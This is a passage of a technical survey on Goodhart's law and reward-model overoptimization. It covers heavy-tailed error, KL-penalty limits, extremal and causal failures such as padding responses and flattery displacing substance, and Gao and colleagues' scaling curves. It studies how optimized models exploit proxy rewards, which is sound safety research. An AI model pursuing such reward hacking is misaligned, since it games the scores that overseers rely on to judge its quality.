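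Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a more general result. Let the score be quality V plus an independent error X. Suppose that X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and that the tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by a factor that grows somewhat faster than t. Then the expected quality of responses that score at least t returns to its original average as t increases. Their proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges:

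- Very low values are rare to begin with, and selection makes them rarer.
- Across a middle range that widens slowly with t, the tail of X is so flat that selection barely changes the relative odds of different qualities.
- Moderately large values would have to combine with moderately large errors, and a single extreme error is a likelier way to reach the threshold.
- Values near t or above it are too rare to matter, because V has the lighter tail.

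What remains is essentially the original distribution of quality.

They also proved a converse for sufficiently light tails. If error becomes vanishingly unlikely to exceed t + 1, relative to its chance of exceeding t, as t grows, and quality has no upper bound, then the expected quality of the selected responses rises without limit as the threshold rises. For any number c, responses of quality below c need at least one more point of error to reach the threshold than responses of quality above c + 1. As the threshold rises, that extra point becomes almost impossible to get, so nearly all the responses that reach it have a quality of at least c.

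Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" to describe the loss of the entire gain in quality, which returns quality to its starting level. When error is independent of quality, a better response is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, so selection can't reduce expected quality below its original average. If the gold reward drops below its starting level, independent error can't be the whole explanation.

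Their simulations show that this can happen at realistic sample sizes. They ran best-of-n up to n = 65,536 on artificial scores in which quality usually had twice the standard deviation of the error. With normal error, quality rose throughout. In five of six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed error, it peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked at a much larger n. With Lévy-distributed error, which is extremely heavy-tailed, quality never rose noticeably.

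A calibrated score would avoid this loss, but when the noise has heavy tails, calibration requires more than multiplying the raw score by a constant. In the two-quality example with power-law noise, a response that scores exactly 4 has a 76% chance of being good, while one that scores exactly 100 has a 51% chance. A calibrated score would rank the first response higher. The loss comes from treating every increase in the raw score as an improvement.

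### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

A KL penalty won't necessarily keep the optimized model away from such extremes. Kwa and colleagues show that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed on the original model's outputs, there are models with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

The construction takes a high threshold t and shifts a probability of c/t onto responses that score above it, leaving the rest of the distribution almost unchanged. This raises the average reward by at least about c. The KL divergence from the original distribution is at most about (c/t) · log(1/p), where p is the original probability of scoring above t. For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/p) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

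For the 1/x³ tail, suppose c is 10 and t is one million. The new model behaves like the original 99,999 times in 100,000, and otherwise produces a response that scores above a million. Its average reward is about 15 higher, yet its KL divergence from the original is roughly 0.0003 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for best-of-2. If the reward were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

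A companion theorem shows that if true quality is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can change average quality only slightly. Together, the theorems imply that a model can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its responses remain about as good as the original model's. Neither theorem assumes that error and quality are independent.

This proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together, which could still improve quality. They deliberately produced the failure by training a 1-billion-parameter language model on a reward plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". Training adjusted the penalty to hold the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with somewhat too many uses of "the". Later it wrote little besides "the", and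 the proxy reward passed one billion. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

### The tails of real reward models

How much this matters in practice depends on the tails of real reward models' score distributions. Kwa and colleagues tested Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model built on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by a Llama chat model.

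The Pythia model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. The Hill estimator uses the largest observations to estimate how quickly a power-law tail falls, and it should settle on a stable value if such a tail exists. It did not settle for Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the better guide because the KL results concern a model's own outputs, and deployed models don't write random tokens.

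Sampling gives little information about very rare outputs, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored about 2.24 and was extremely improbable under the Llama model, with a log-probability near −1,340. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. With a heavy-tailed reward, a model could instead raise its average reward a lot with little KL divergence.

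These results are consistent with light tails, but they cover only two small models and a search that examined a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The gibberish from Zhang and colleagues scored very high on a stronger reward model, but that doesn't show a heavy tail. The theorem depends on how likely the original model is to produce such text, and an ordinary language model almost never would.

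The tests also measured scores rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed error, because equally extreme quality would otherwise have to cancel out the extreme errors, which they consider unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that such cancellation may be common. A disastrous response that gets an ordinary score has an enormous error, which a histogram of scores can't reveal. Such errors would also depend on quality, so the theorems about independent error wouldn't apply to them.

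*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the Hill estimator to choose a selection rule for each prompt, selecting aggressively when the tail of the scores is light and cautiously when it is heavy. This outperformed fixed rules such as best-of-n across mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests. However, the method first rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1, and it treats a tail as heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. In the paper's model, a tail parameter of 2 puts 10% of responses within 0.01 of the top score, while a parameter of 0.5 puts only one in 10,000 there. Bounded scores can't be heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense, so the method's success isn't evidence for or against their measurements.

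A more direct check is whether the highest scores go to good responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) plotted four reward models' scores for correct and incorrect answers to one school mathematics problem. For the best of the four, ArmoRM, the highest-scoring incorrect answer fell below the highest-scoring correct one, so best-of-n with a large enough n would always choose a correct answer. This result covers only one prompt and one small language model's answers. Similar plots for many prompts would be better evidence of the risk from strong selection than the shape of the overall score distribution is.

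Rewards tied to real-world outcomes may behave differently. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks for profit, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward would make its tail light but would also remove the agent's incentive to care about very large gains and losses.

### When the error depends on quality

Light-tailed error guarantees that stronger selection raises quality only if the error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to fail in practice. In their counterexample, quality is standard normal, responses with a quality between −1 and 1 receive normal noise of variance 4, and all others receive none. The noise averages zero at every level of quality and its tails are light. But almost all very high scores come from middling responses with lucky errors, so strong selection leaves expected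 quality stuck at about 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but selection still favors the best of the middling responses.) If every response received the same noise, expected quality would rise without limit. Scoring excellent responses more accurately therefore makes the outcome worse, because they can no longer benefit from the lucky errors that raise middling responses' scores.

Dependence doesn't always produce a ceiling. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the case where goal and error are jointly normal with covariance c. The slope of the goal on the score becomes

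(Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(error) + 2c).

This is still a constant, so the goal either always rises with the score or always falls. It falls only if c is more negative than −Var(G), in which case the score was negatively correlated with the goal from the start. Jointly normal variables therefore can't produce a gold reward that first rises and then falls, whatever their covariance.

With other distributions, the damage can be worse than with any independent error. Majka and El-Mhamdi also studied a goal that is never negative and averages 1, with power-law error that tends to be largest when the goal is close to zero. Strong selection then drives the expected goal to zero, its minimum. In this example, a lighter tail makes the decline faster. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the expected goal falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance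 at every level of the goal. Only the error's tail varies, and it is heavier for worse outcomes, so the most extreme scores come from the worst options.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of this general kind caused the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. If the error in those reward models had been light-tailed and independent, the gold reward should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested. But they prefer the explanation that optimizing for high error activates features that raise the proxy reward but are undesirable under the true goal. Such dependence could arise if a feature predicts quality among ordinary responses but becomes harmful when optimization takes it much further.

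## Extremal failure: following a correlation past the range where it held

A feature that becomes harmful when an optimizer pushes it too far is a case of extremal Goodhart. Unlike independent random error, extremal Goodhart can reduce quality below its starting level. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to out-of-sample prediction in statistics and describe two forms. The fitted relationship may have been too simple, or the relationship itself may change.

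*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses the term differently, calling a failure extremal if optimizing past some threshold makes the true outcome worse, whatever the reason. That definition would include failures from heavy-tailed error, where strong selection can make the correlation between score and goal negative, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes. It would exclude a feature whose benefit levels off, even though the correlation that justified rewarding it has gone. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition is more useful for finding causes, because it depends on where the old relationship held and not on how bad the result is.

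### A fit that is too simple

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "model insufficiency" for cases where the true relationship is the same everywhere but the model approximates it with a simpler one. For example, a straight line may fit well because the curved part of the relationship is small in the observed region, but selection then moves to a region where the curved part is large.

The earlier example, in which 0.5 × length was a calibrated score, needs only a small change to fail like this. Let L be a response's length in standard deviations from the mean, and suppose that extra length brings diminishing returns, so that expected quality is

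0.5L − 0.1(L² − 1).

With normally distributed lengths, the best straight-line fit to the training data is still 0.5L, because the squared term averages zero and is uncorrelated with L. If quality has variance 1, the line explains 25% of it, and adding the squared term raises that only to 27%. But quality peaks at 0.73 when L = 2.5, falls to zero near L = 5.2, and is −0.5 at L = 6, where the score is 3.

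The table shows the average result of optimizing the score 0.5L. For the KL penalty, it uses the ideal solution, which raises the average length by 0.5/β standard deviations.

| Optimization | KL divergence (nats) | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 1.8 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.62 | 0.66 |
| Best of 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.93 | 0.53 |
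| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 3.1 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.125 | 8.0 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 12.5 | 2.50 | 0.00 |

Under both methods, quality rises and then falls while the score keeps climbing. The decline is gradual, and the missing term already reduces quality at best-of-16, which picks responses of fairly ordinary length. At β = 0.1 the relationship has fully reversed. The slope of quality on length is −0.5 among the optimized responses, compared with +0.5 in training.

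More comparisons would not help a linear model, since they would only make its estimated slope of 0.5 more precise. A more flexible model could fit the curve, and about 150 direct ratings of quality would be enough to detect the squared term at two standard errors. Real reward models can also fit curves, so *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small non-linear network to describe how a trained reward model's scores depend on length. But flexibility helps only where there are data. Only about one training response in 740 is longer than L = 3, so two curves that match up to that point can differ widely at L = 6.

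The single peak in this example comes from the shape of the curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as optimization gets stronger. The theorem assumes only that the true reward is bounded, which seems too weak. If expected quality were sin(L/2), which is bounded, raising the average length would make average quality rise and fall repeatedly. Developers who see quality start to drop therefore can't be sure it will keep dropping, though it is natural to expect a single peak when a good thing has diminishing returns.

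### A relationship that changes

Manheim and Garrabrant's other form of extremal failure is a change in regime. In their simple model, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant up to some threshold, and plus a different constant above it. Their examples are a wind gauge that may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, and the relationship between height and wind speed, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The fit can be exact throughout the observed region, in which case no amount of checking there would reveal the change.

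A length limit could cause the same failure in a reward model. Suppose a chat system cuts off every answer at 1,000 tokens, and the training comparisons included only much shorter answers. Longer answers may have been better across that whole range, and the reward model may have learned exactly how much better. But once the optimized model's answers reach the limit, adding explanation at the start pushes the conclusion past the cutoff.

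Tien and colleagues measured extremal failure in a feeding robot whose reward model had learned a relationship that held only as far as the person's mouth.

Optimizers also push features to their limits in language models. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The model moved those features until it hit the limit on output tokens. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero throughout. This isn't a clear case of extremal failure. The true reward never rose with the proxy, so there is no sign of a useful correlation that later broke.

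### Directions the training data left open

In both of these forms, the reward model learned a real correlation and the optimizer followed it past the range where it held. A score can also be wrong because the training data contained almost no information about the feature.

In a linear reward model, each comparison changes a feature's weight in proportion to how much the two responses differ on that feature. If they never differ, the weight keeps its initial value, unless the training method also shrinks unused weights. If they differ only slightly, the data give only an imprecise estimate of the weight. For example, suppose developers estimate a weight from 10,000 quality ratings, each with an error of variance 1. The weight's standard error is 0.01/s, where s is the feature's standard deviation in the data. The table shows how large a score error to expect when an optimizer moves the feature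 five units.

| Feature's standard deviation in training | Standard error of its weight | Typical score error after a five-unit move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 5 |

An optimizer will exploit whichever of these poorly determined weights happen to be large and positive. There was no trend in the data for the resulting high scores to extend. The high-scoring gibberish that Zhang and colleagues produced may be an example.

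No learning method can remove the problem without further assumptions. Zhao (2026) proves this for yes-or-no labels in *From Approximation to Emergence*. If no training example falls in some region, two versions of the task can agree on all the training data and have opposite labels in that region. The learner can't tell them apart, so it gives the same answers in both. If an optimized model puts 30% of its outputs in the region, the learner must be wrong on at least 15% of all outputs in at least one version.

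This argument also applies to responses six standard deviations longer than average, which make up about one in a billion of the training distribution. At L = 6, the wrong score of 3 comes from extending a well-measured trend, whereas along an unvarying direction the wrong score comes from the initial weights and chance. Zhao's "reward-model generalization gap" is the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized model's outputs. Either problem would widen that gap, so we can't tell the cause from its size alone.

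### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by two conditions. First, the proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the behavior of a base policy, which in RLHF is the language model before optimization. Second, optimizing the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

Under this definition, optimizing the negative of the true reward isn't reward hacking, even though it makes things worse, because the negative was never a reasonable proxy. A policy that ends up mediocre but still better than the base policy hasn't hacked the proxy either, so reward hacking is a stricter standard than overoptimization. In the length example with β = 0.125, average quality is 0.40, which is below the peak but above the starting level of zero, so the policy is overoptimized without having hacked the proxy.

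Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five environments. In each, the two rewards correlated under the base policy, and optimizing the proxy without any penalty lowered the true reward below the base policy's. In one, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears watered. The true reward fell from 5.86 to 2.35. In a diabetes simulation, the proxy rewarded cheaper treatment. Giving slightly less insulin at each step keeps each action close to the base policy's, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A system that acts over many steps can therefore leave the familiar region without ever taking an unusual action, whereas a system that gives a single response to a single prompt can leave it only by giving an unusual response.

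They also prove a lower bound on the true reward, similar in form to the one by Liu and colleagues. The bound is very conservative because it has to hold for every true reward with the same correlation, including ones that decline much sooner. In the length example, where r is 0.5, it rules out a loss only until the average length has risen by 0.74 standard deviations, although quality improves until the rise reaches 2.5.

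The definition allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount, and for any reason, on outputs that the base policy rarely or never produces. An overextended trend and an unconstrained weight can therefore both qualify, provided that the proxy as a whole initially correlated with the true reward.

### Linear rewards and the limits of behavior

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains how quality can rise and then fall even when the rewards contain no curve or threshold. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The possible policies then form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, and the average reward is a linear function on it, so each reward function corresponds to a direction of steepest increase.

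If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the steepest path up the proxy from inside the polytope also raises the true reward until it reaches a side. The path then has to turn and run along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each later side that forces a turn.

For example, let x be the share of an answer's token budget used for substance and y the share used for flattery, so that x + y can't exceed 1. The true reward is x, and the proxy is x + 2y. The angle between their gradients is 63 degrees. Starting from x = y = 0.1, steepest ascent on the proxy adds one part substance for every two parts flattery until the budget runs out at x = 0.37 and y = 0.63. After that, the only way to raise the proxy is to replace substance with flattery, so the true reward falls from 0.37 to zero, even though each unit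 of substance is still worth the same.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated environments, such as grids and decision trees, using proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often learned reward models fail, but it shows that the pattern can occur without a specially constructed case.

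If developers know the largest possible angle between the two rewards, they can avoid the drop by stopping once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below a threshold that depends on that angle. In the budget example, this rule stops exactly where the budget runs out. It prevented every drop in the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If developers assume too small an angle, the rule no longer guarantees that they will avoid the drop.

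### A rare response with the highest reward

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part:

reward = α · q + (1 − α) · s.

Here q is the probability that a response is acceptable, s is a feature that people rewarded in the preference data but that doesn't itself make a response acceptable, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the spurious part of the reward contributes a factor of e^((1−α)s/β) to each response's probability. If this factor has the same average at every level of q, the spurious part acts like independent noise. If the factor is larger for less acceptable responses, it counteracts the true part of the reward and can outweigh it when optimization is strong enough.

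Gans warns that a change of environment can cause this failure. High values of s may accompany acceptable responses in the preference data but not in deployment. Zhao describes a simple version in which the probability that a feature matches the correct label depends on the environment. If that probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2, the accuracy of a model that relies on the feature drops from 90% to 20%.

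Gans promises a "two-point example" in which the reward looks predictive in training but optimizing it lowers the true acceptance rate. The worked example, which sets the weight α to 0.6, instead has three possible responses and needs no change of environment.

| Response | Original probability | Acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
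| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The original model's average acceptability is 0.743, and the correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88. Mild optimization helps because it mostly replaces B with A, and average acceptability rises to about 0.86 when β is near 0.035. Once B has almost disappeared, the only way to gain more reward is to replace A with C. Average acceptability drops below its original level when β is less than about 0.008, and it approaches 0.4 as β goes to zero. Best-of-n shows the same pattern, with average acceptability at 0.84 for n = 4 and 0.58 for n = 50.

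This is the turn that Karwowski and colleagues describe, with the end of B corresponding to the side of the polytope. C makes up one response in 50, so it is within the training distribution, and a reward model could have learned to score it correctly. The overall correlation stays high despite the mistake because C is rare.

The example also shows why we can't infer much about the feature an optimizer exploits from a proxy's correlation with the goal. The reward predicts acceptability because acceptability is one of its components. The spurious feature was negatively correlated with acceptability from the start, so optimizing for it didn't break any useful correlation.

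### Comparing the assumptions

The three treatments differ in what they assume about the proxy and in what they count as a failure.

| | Laidlaw and colleagues | Karwowski and colleagues | Gans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between proxy and goal | Positive correlation on the base policy's behavior | Angle between the two rewards across all possible policies | True acceptability is one part of the reward |
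| Source of the failure | Behavior for which the correlation no longer holds | A limit that forces the optimizer to change direction | A spurious part that is higher for less acceptable responses |
| What counts as failure | True reward below the base policy's | Any fall in true reward from its peak | Lower acceptability than the original model's |

Their measures of a good proxy can give very different results. In Gans's example, the correlation is 0.88, yet the angle between reward and acceptability is exactly 90 degrees, which means the reward is no guide to acceptability by that measure. The correlation weights each response by how often the original model gives it, so C hardly affects it, while the angle weights all three responses equally. Ordinary reward-model training and testing are closer to the correlation, because they use responses sampled from a model. Estimating the angle would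 require knowing the quality of responses that the model almost never gives, which strong optimization makes common.

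## How real features and model errors map onto the two failures

A proxy's overall correlation with the goal doesn't show which feature an optimizer will exploit, so each exploit needs its own diagnosis. Most cases can be separated by asking whether the exploited pattern predicted the label over the training distribution or the reward model favored it by mistake, and whether the exploiting responses lie within the range that the training data covered well. Neither answer determines the other, so there are four combinations.

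| | Inside the familiar range | Outside the familiar range |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern predicted the label (real feature) | Selection on an imperfect feature with too much weight. Best-of-16 on unscaled length gives a score of 1.77 and a quality of 0.88. | A real trend continued too far. With diminishing returns to length, a response six standard deviations longer than average scores 3 and has a quality of −0.5. |
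| The pattern did not predict the label (model error) | Chance errors in the fitted weights. With 100 slightly wrong weights, best-of-16 gives a score of 2.50 and a quality of 1.25. | Weights that the data left open. Gibberish scores 33.64 on average, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's reference answers. |

The left column is regressional failure and the right column is extremal failure, so real features and model errors can each lead to either one. The feeding robot's failure was extremal even though signed position was a real feature. Chance errors in a hundred weights reflect no regularity, but they inflate the scores of ordinary responses, which is a regressional failure.

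It is less certain that the gibberish belongs in its column. If the proxy is the whole score, a relationship broke down, because the score tracked quality on ordinary text. But the token patterns that earned the high scores were probably never related to quality.

Failures inside the familiar range aren't always mild. In the three-response example from Gans, hard optimization favors a bad response that was already in the training distribution. The spurious feature belongs in the top row because people rewarded it in the preference data, even though it went with lower acceptability from the start. The rows sort patterns by the label, which is not always the true goal.

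The line between the columns is also blurry. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues trained each reward model on 90,000 pairs, or 180,000 responses. Best-of-1,000 typically picks a response from the top thousandth by score, and about 180 of the training responses would have ranked that high for their own prompts. At n = 60,000, only about three would. The training data includes such responses but doesn't cover them well. A response can also be ordinary in every feature and extreme overall. If an optimizer shifts each of 100 independent features by half a standard deviation, no single feature looks unusual, but their sum moves by five of its own standard deviations and the KL divergence is 12.5 nats.

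### Padding at fixed content

Causal Goodhart doesn't belong in any of the four cells. Suppose informativeness and wordiness are independent and standard normal, quality equals informativeness, and

length = 0.5 × informativeness + 0.87 × wordiness.

Length then has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and 0.5 × length is a calibrated score. Best-of-16 picks responses with an average length of 1.77, an average score of 0.88 and an average quality of 0.88. If the optimizer instead adds filler to the original responses until their average length is 1.77, their average score is again 0.88, but their average quality is still zero. The failure comes entirely from how the responses got longer, because length is a real feature here, the reward model gives it exactly the right weight for natural text, and the padded responses are as long on average as those that best-of-16 picks.

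Garrabrant gave a test for causal failure in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post that introduced the four kinds. The failure goes away if one samples cases with a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise the proxy. Best-of-n only samples, so it can't produce this failure on its own. The ideal solution under a KL penalty can't either, because it reweights responses that the original model already gives and treats two equally long ones alike, whether their length comes from content or filler. Actual reinforcement learning adjusts the model step by step toward whatever raises the score most easily, and adding filler is probably easier than adding information. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, which suggests that training can end up far from the ideal reweighting.

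Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three forms of causal failure, in which someone intervenes on a shared cause of the goal and the measure, on a step between them, or on the measure itself. Padding belongs to the last form, metric manipulation, which they illustrate with a teacher who changes test scores. They add that when an optimizer selects instead of intervening, the same causal mistake leads to regressional or extremal failure. Whether the causal label applies therefore depends on both the feature and the optimizer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a clear case of metric manipulation from prompt optimization. A changed prompt that mimicked the wording of the expected rationales raised a model's score for matching them from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

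Causal failure is also the closest match to the 2019 account of adversarial examples by Ilyas and colleagues. In that account, an attack changes a pattern that predicts the class in natural images but leaves the object in the photograph alone. Padding likewise changes a pattern that predicts quality in natural responses without changing the content. In both cases the correlation is real, and it fails because someone changes the feature without changing what it used to accompany. Neither regressional nor extremal Goodhart requires such a change.

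### One feature, three failures

Length can fail in all three ways within a single project. This example assumes the same model of length and quality, except that the reward model overweights length, so the score is 0.7 × length. It also assumes that filler does no harm up to a length of 3, and that each further unit lowers quality by 0.3 because readers lose track of the argument. The table tracks one typical response.

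| Step | Length | Score | Expected quality | Failure added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response from the original model | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Best-of-16 picks a long response | 1.77 | 1.24 | 0.88 | Regressional |
| Training pads it at fixed content | 3 | 2.10 | 0.88 | Causal |
| Training keeps padding | 6 | 4.20 | −0.02 | Extremal |

By the end, the score exceeds quality by 4.22 points. The overweighted length of the selected response accounts for 0.35 of that gap, the harmless padding for 0.86 and the harmful padding for 3.00. Someone who saw only the final score and quality couldn't work out this breakdown. The order can also differ, since an optimizer that finds padding immediately may skip the stage where longer responses are better.

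*Better Call Reward* shows what the last stage can look like, although its proxy was a hand-written formula for citations, legal jargon and length, not a learned reward model. The formula rewarded length up to about 308 words, more than could fit in the 256-token limit. Average response length grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250, which left little room for the required answer line at the end. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Of the roughly 35 responses that still gave an answer, 65.7% were right, compared with 55.6% before training. This is weak evidence that the model kept its ability and mostly ran out of room. The researchers can't yet rule out that it also learned to avoid committing to an answer.

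### The 2022 scaling experiment

Gao and colleagues made the best-known attempt to identify these failures from data. They used GPT-3 models, mainly optimizing one with 1.2 billion parameters that had already been trained on human demonstrations. The gold reward model scored pairs of this model's responses and always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually without a KL penalty.

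With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the original model's gold reward set to zero, they fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Both curves rise more steeply when α is larger and fall earlier when β is larger. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly after its peak and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

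"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found its formulas for best-of-n and reinforcement learning by trial and error. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then successfully predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000. The paper expresses less confidence in the reinforcement learning formula near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, and β fell as the reward models grew. The size of the language model mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so it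 affected the gold reward much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets the coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. The proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to d, and the paper uses the difference between its slope and α to measure regressional Goodhart. It attributes the β term, which lowers the gold reward, mostly to extremal Goodhart, since optimization moves responses out of the reward model's training distribution and weakens the relationship between proxy and gold reward. On this reading, larger reward models have a smaller β because they are more robust. The paper expects causal failure to look much like regressional failure in its curves.

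### Can the curves identify the cause?

This reading is exactly right in one idealized case, the example with diminishing returns, where a reward model fits a straight line to length and leaves out a squared term. Under the ideal KL-penalized solution, the average score is 0.71d and the average quality is d(0.71 − 0.2d). The quality formula has the same form as the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. Score and quality have the same linear term because the score is calibrated on ordinary responses, and the negative term in quality comes entirely from the missing squared term.

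Other causes can produce the same curve, however. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from an identity for best-of-n:

average quality = ∫ Q(v) · n · v^(n−1) dv, for v from 0 to 1,

where Q(v) is the average quality of responses at score percentile v. Nothing else about the reward model affects the result. In the length example, Q starts to fall above the 99.4th percentile because the responses there are too long. Another reward model might mistake some mediocre answers of ordinary length for excellent ones and end up with the same Q. The two best-of-n curves would then be identical at every n, although one failure is extremal and the other is a model error inside the familiar range.

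Gui and colleagues also prove that the quality curve can't have more turning points than Q. A rise and fall therefore shows that responses near the top of the score range are worse than those somewhat below them, but not why. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists four possible shapes: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline. The curve can turn more than once if Q does. Error alone doesn't guarantee any of these shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount never causes a decline, even though all its scores are wrong.

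Two kinds of random error can make Q turn down without any feature leaving its familiar range. One is independent error with heavy tails, which *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* presents as a purely regressional failure. In simulations up to n = 512, Gui and colleagues found that when the tails were heavy enough, Q clearly rose and then fell at every strength of correlation they tried. With lighter power-law tails, Q must also fall eventually, but it had not done so by n = 512, so a curve that is still rising may fall at larger n.

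The other kind is normally distributed error that is larger for worse responses. In four of six simulations with this error, quality rose and then fell. In the worst one, it ended below the quality of a randomly chosen response. One of the failing reward models still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

An experiment on real answers supports the same point. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored the same answers in several ways. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B saw both question and answer, correctness peaked at n = 64 and then showed no statistically clear decline. When it saw only the answer, correctness peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower by n = 256. The answers were the same in both cases, so the decline can't have come from optimization reaching stranger ones. Replacing the question with a placeholder didn't cause a clear decline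 either, so the changed chat format may have mattered more than the missing question.

### Problems with the linear term

The regressional half of the interpretation has a different weakness. Gao and colleagues rescaled the reward models' scores, which can hide regressional failure without reducing it. Suppose quality has variance 1 and independent normal noise has variance 3. Under the ideal KL-penalized solution, the raw score rises by 2.83d and quality by 0.71d. Dividing the score by 4 calibrates it, so both rise by 0.71d, but noise still halves the gain in quality, which would be 1.41d with a noiseless score. If the rescaling worked well, any remaining difference in slope probably has a cause other than noise, such as padding.

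Adding the KL penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward at the same KL divergence, so the gap can't depend only on the reward model's error. In a forum discussion of the paper, Leo Gao guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence and may do some additional exploitation along the way.

It is also unclear why one α fitted every reward model in reinforcement learning. Bigger reward models generally predicted the gold labels better, which should mean less regressional loss and a higher α. Part of the difficulty may be that the formula's split into two terms depends on the unit of KL divergence. Measuring the divergence in bits instead of nats leaves the curve the same but increases both the linear term and the subtracted term by 0.18βd. The amount of regressional failure shouldn't depend on the unit. The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem.

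When a commenter on the forum doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly, leogao replied that the part due to well-behaved independent noise can be cleanly separated, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

### Later work on the curves

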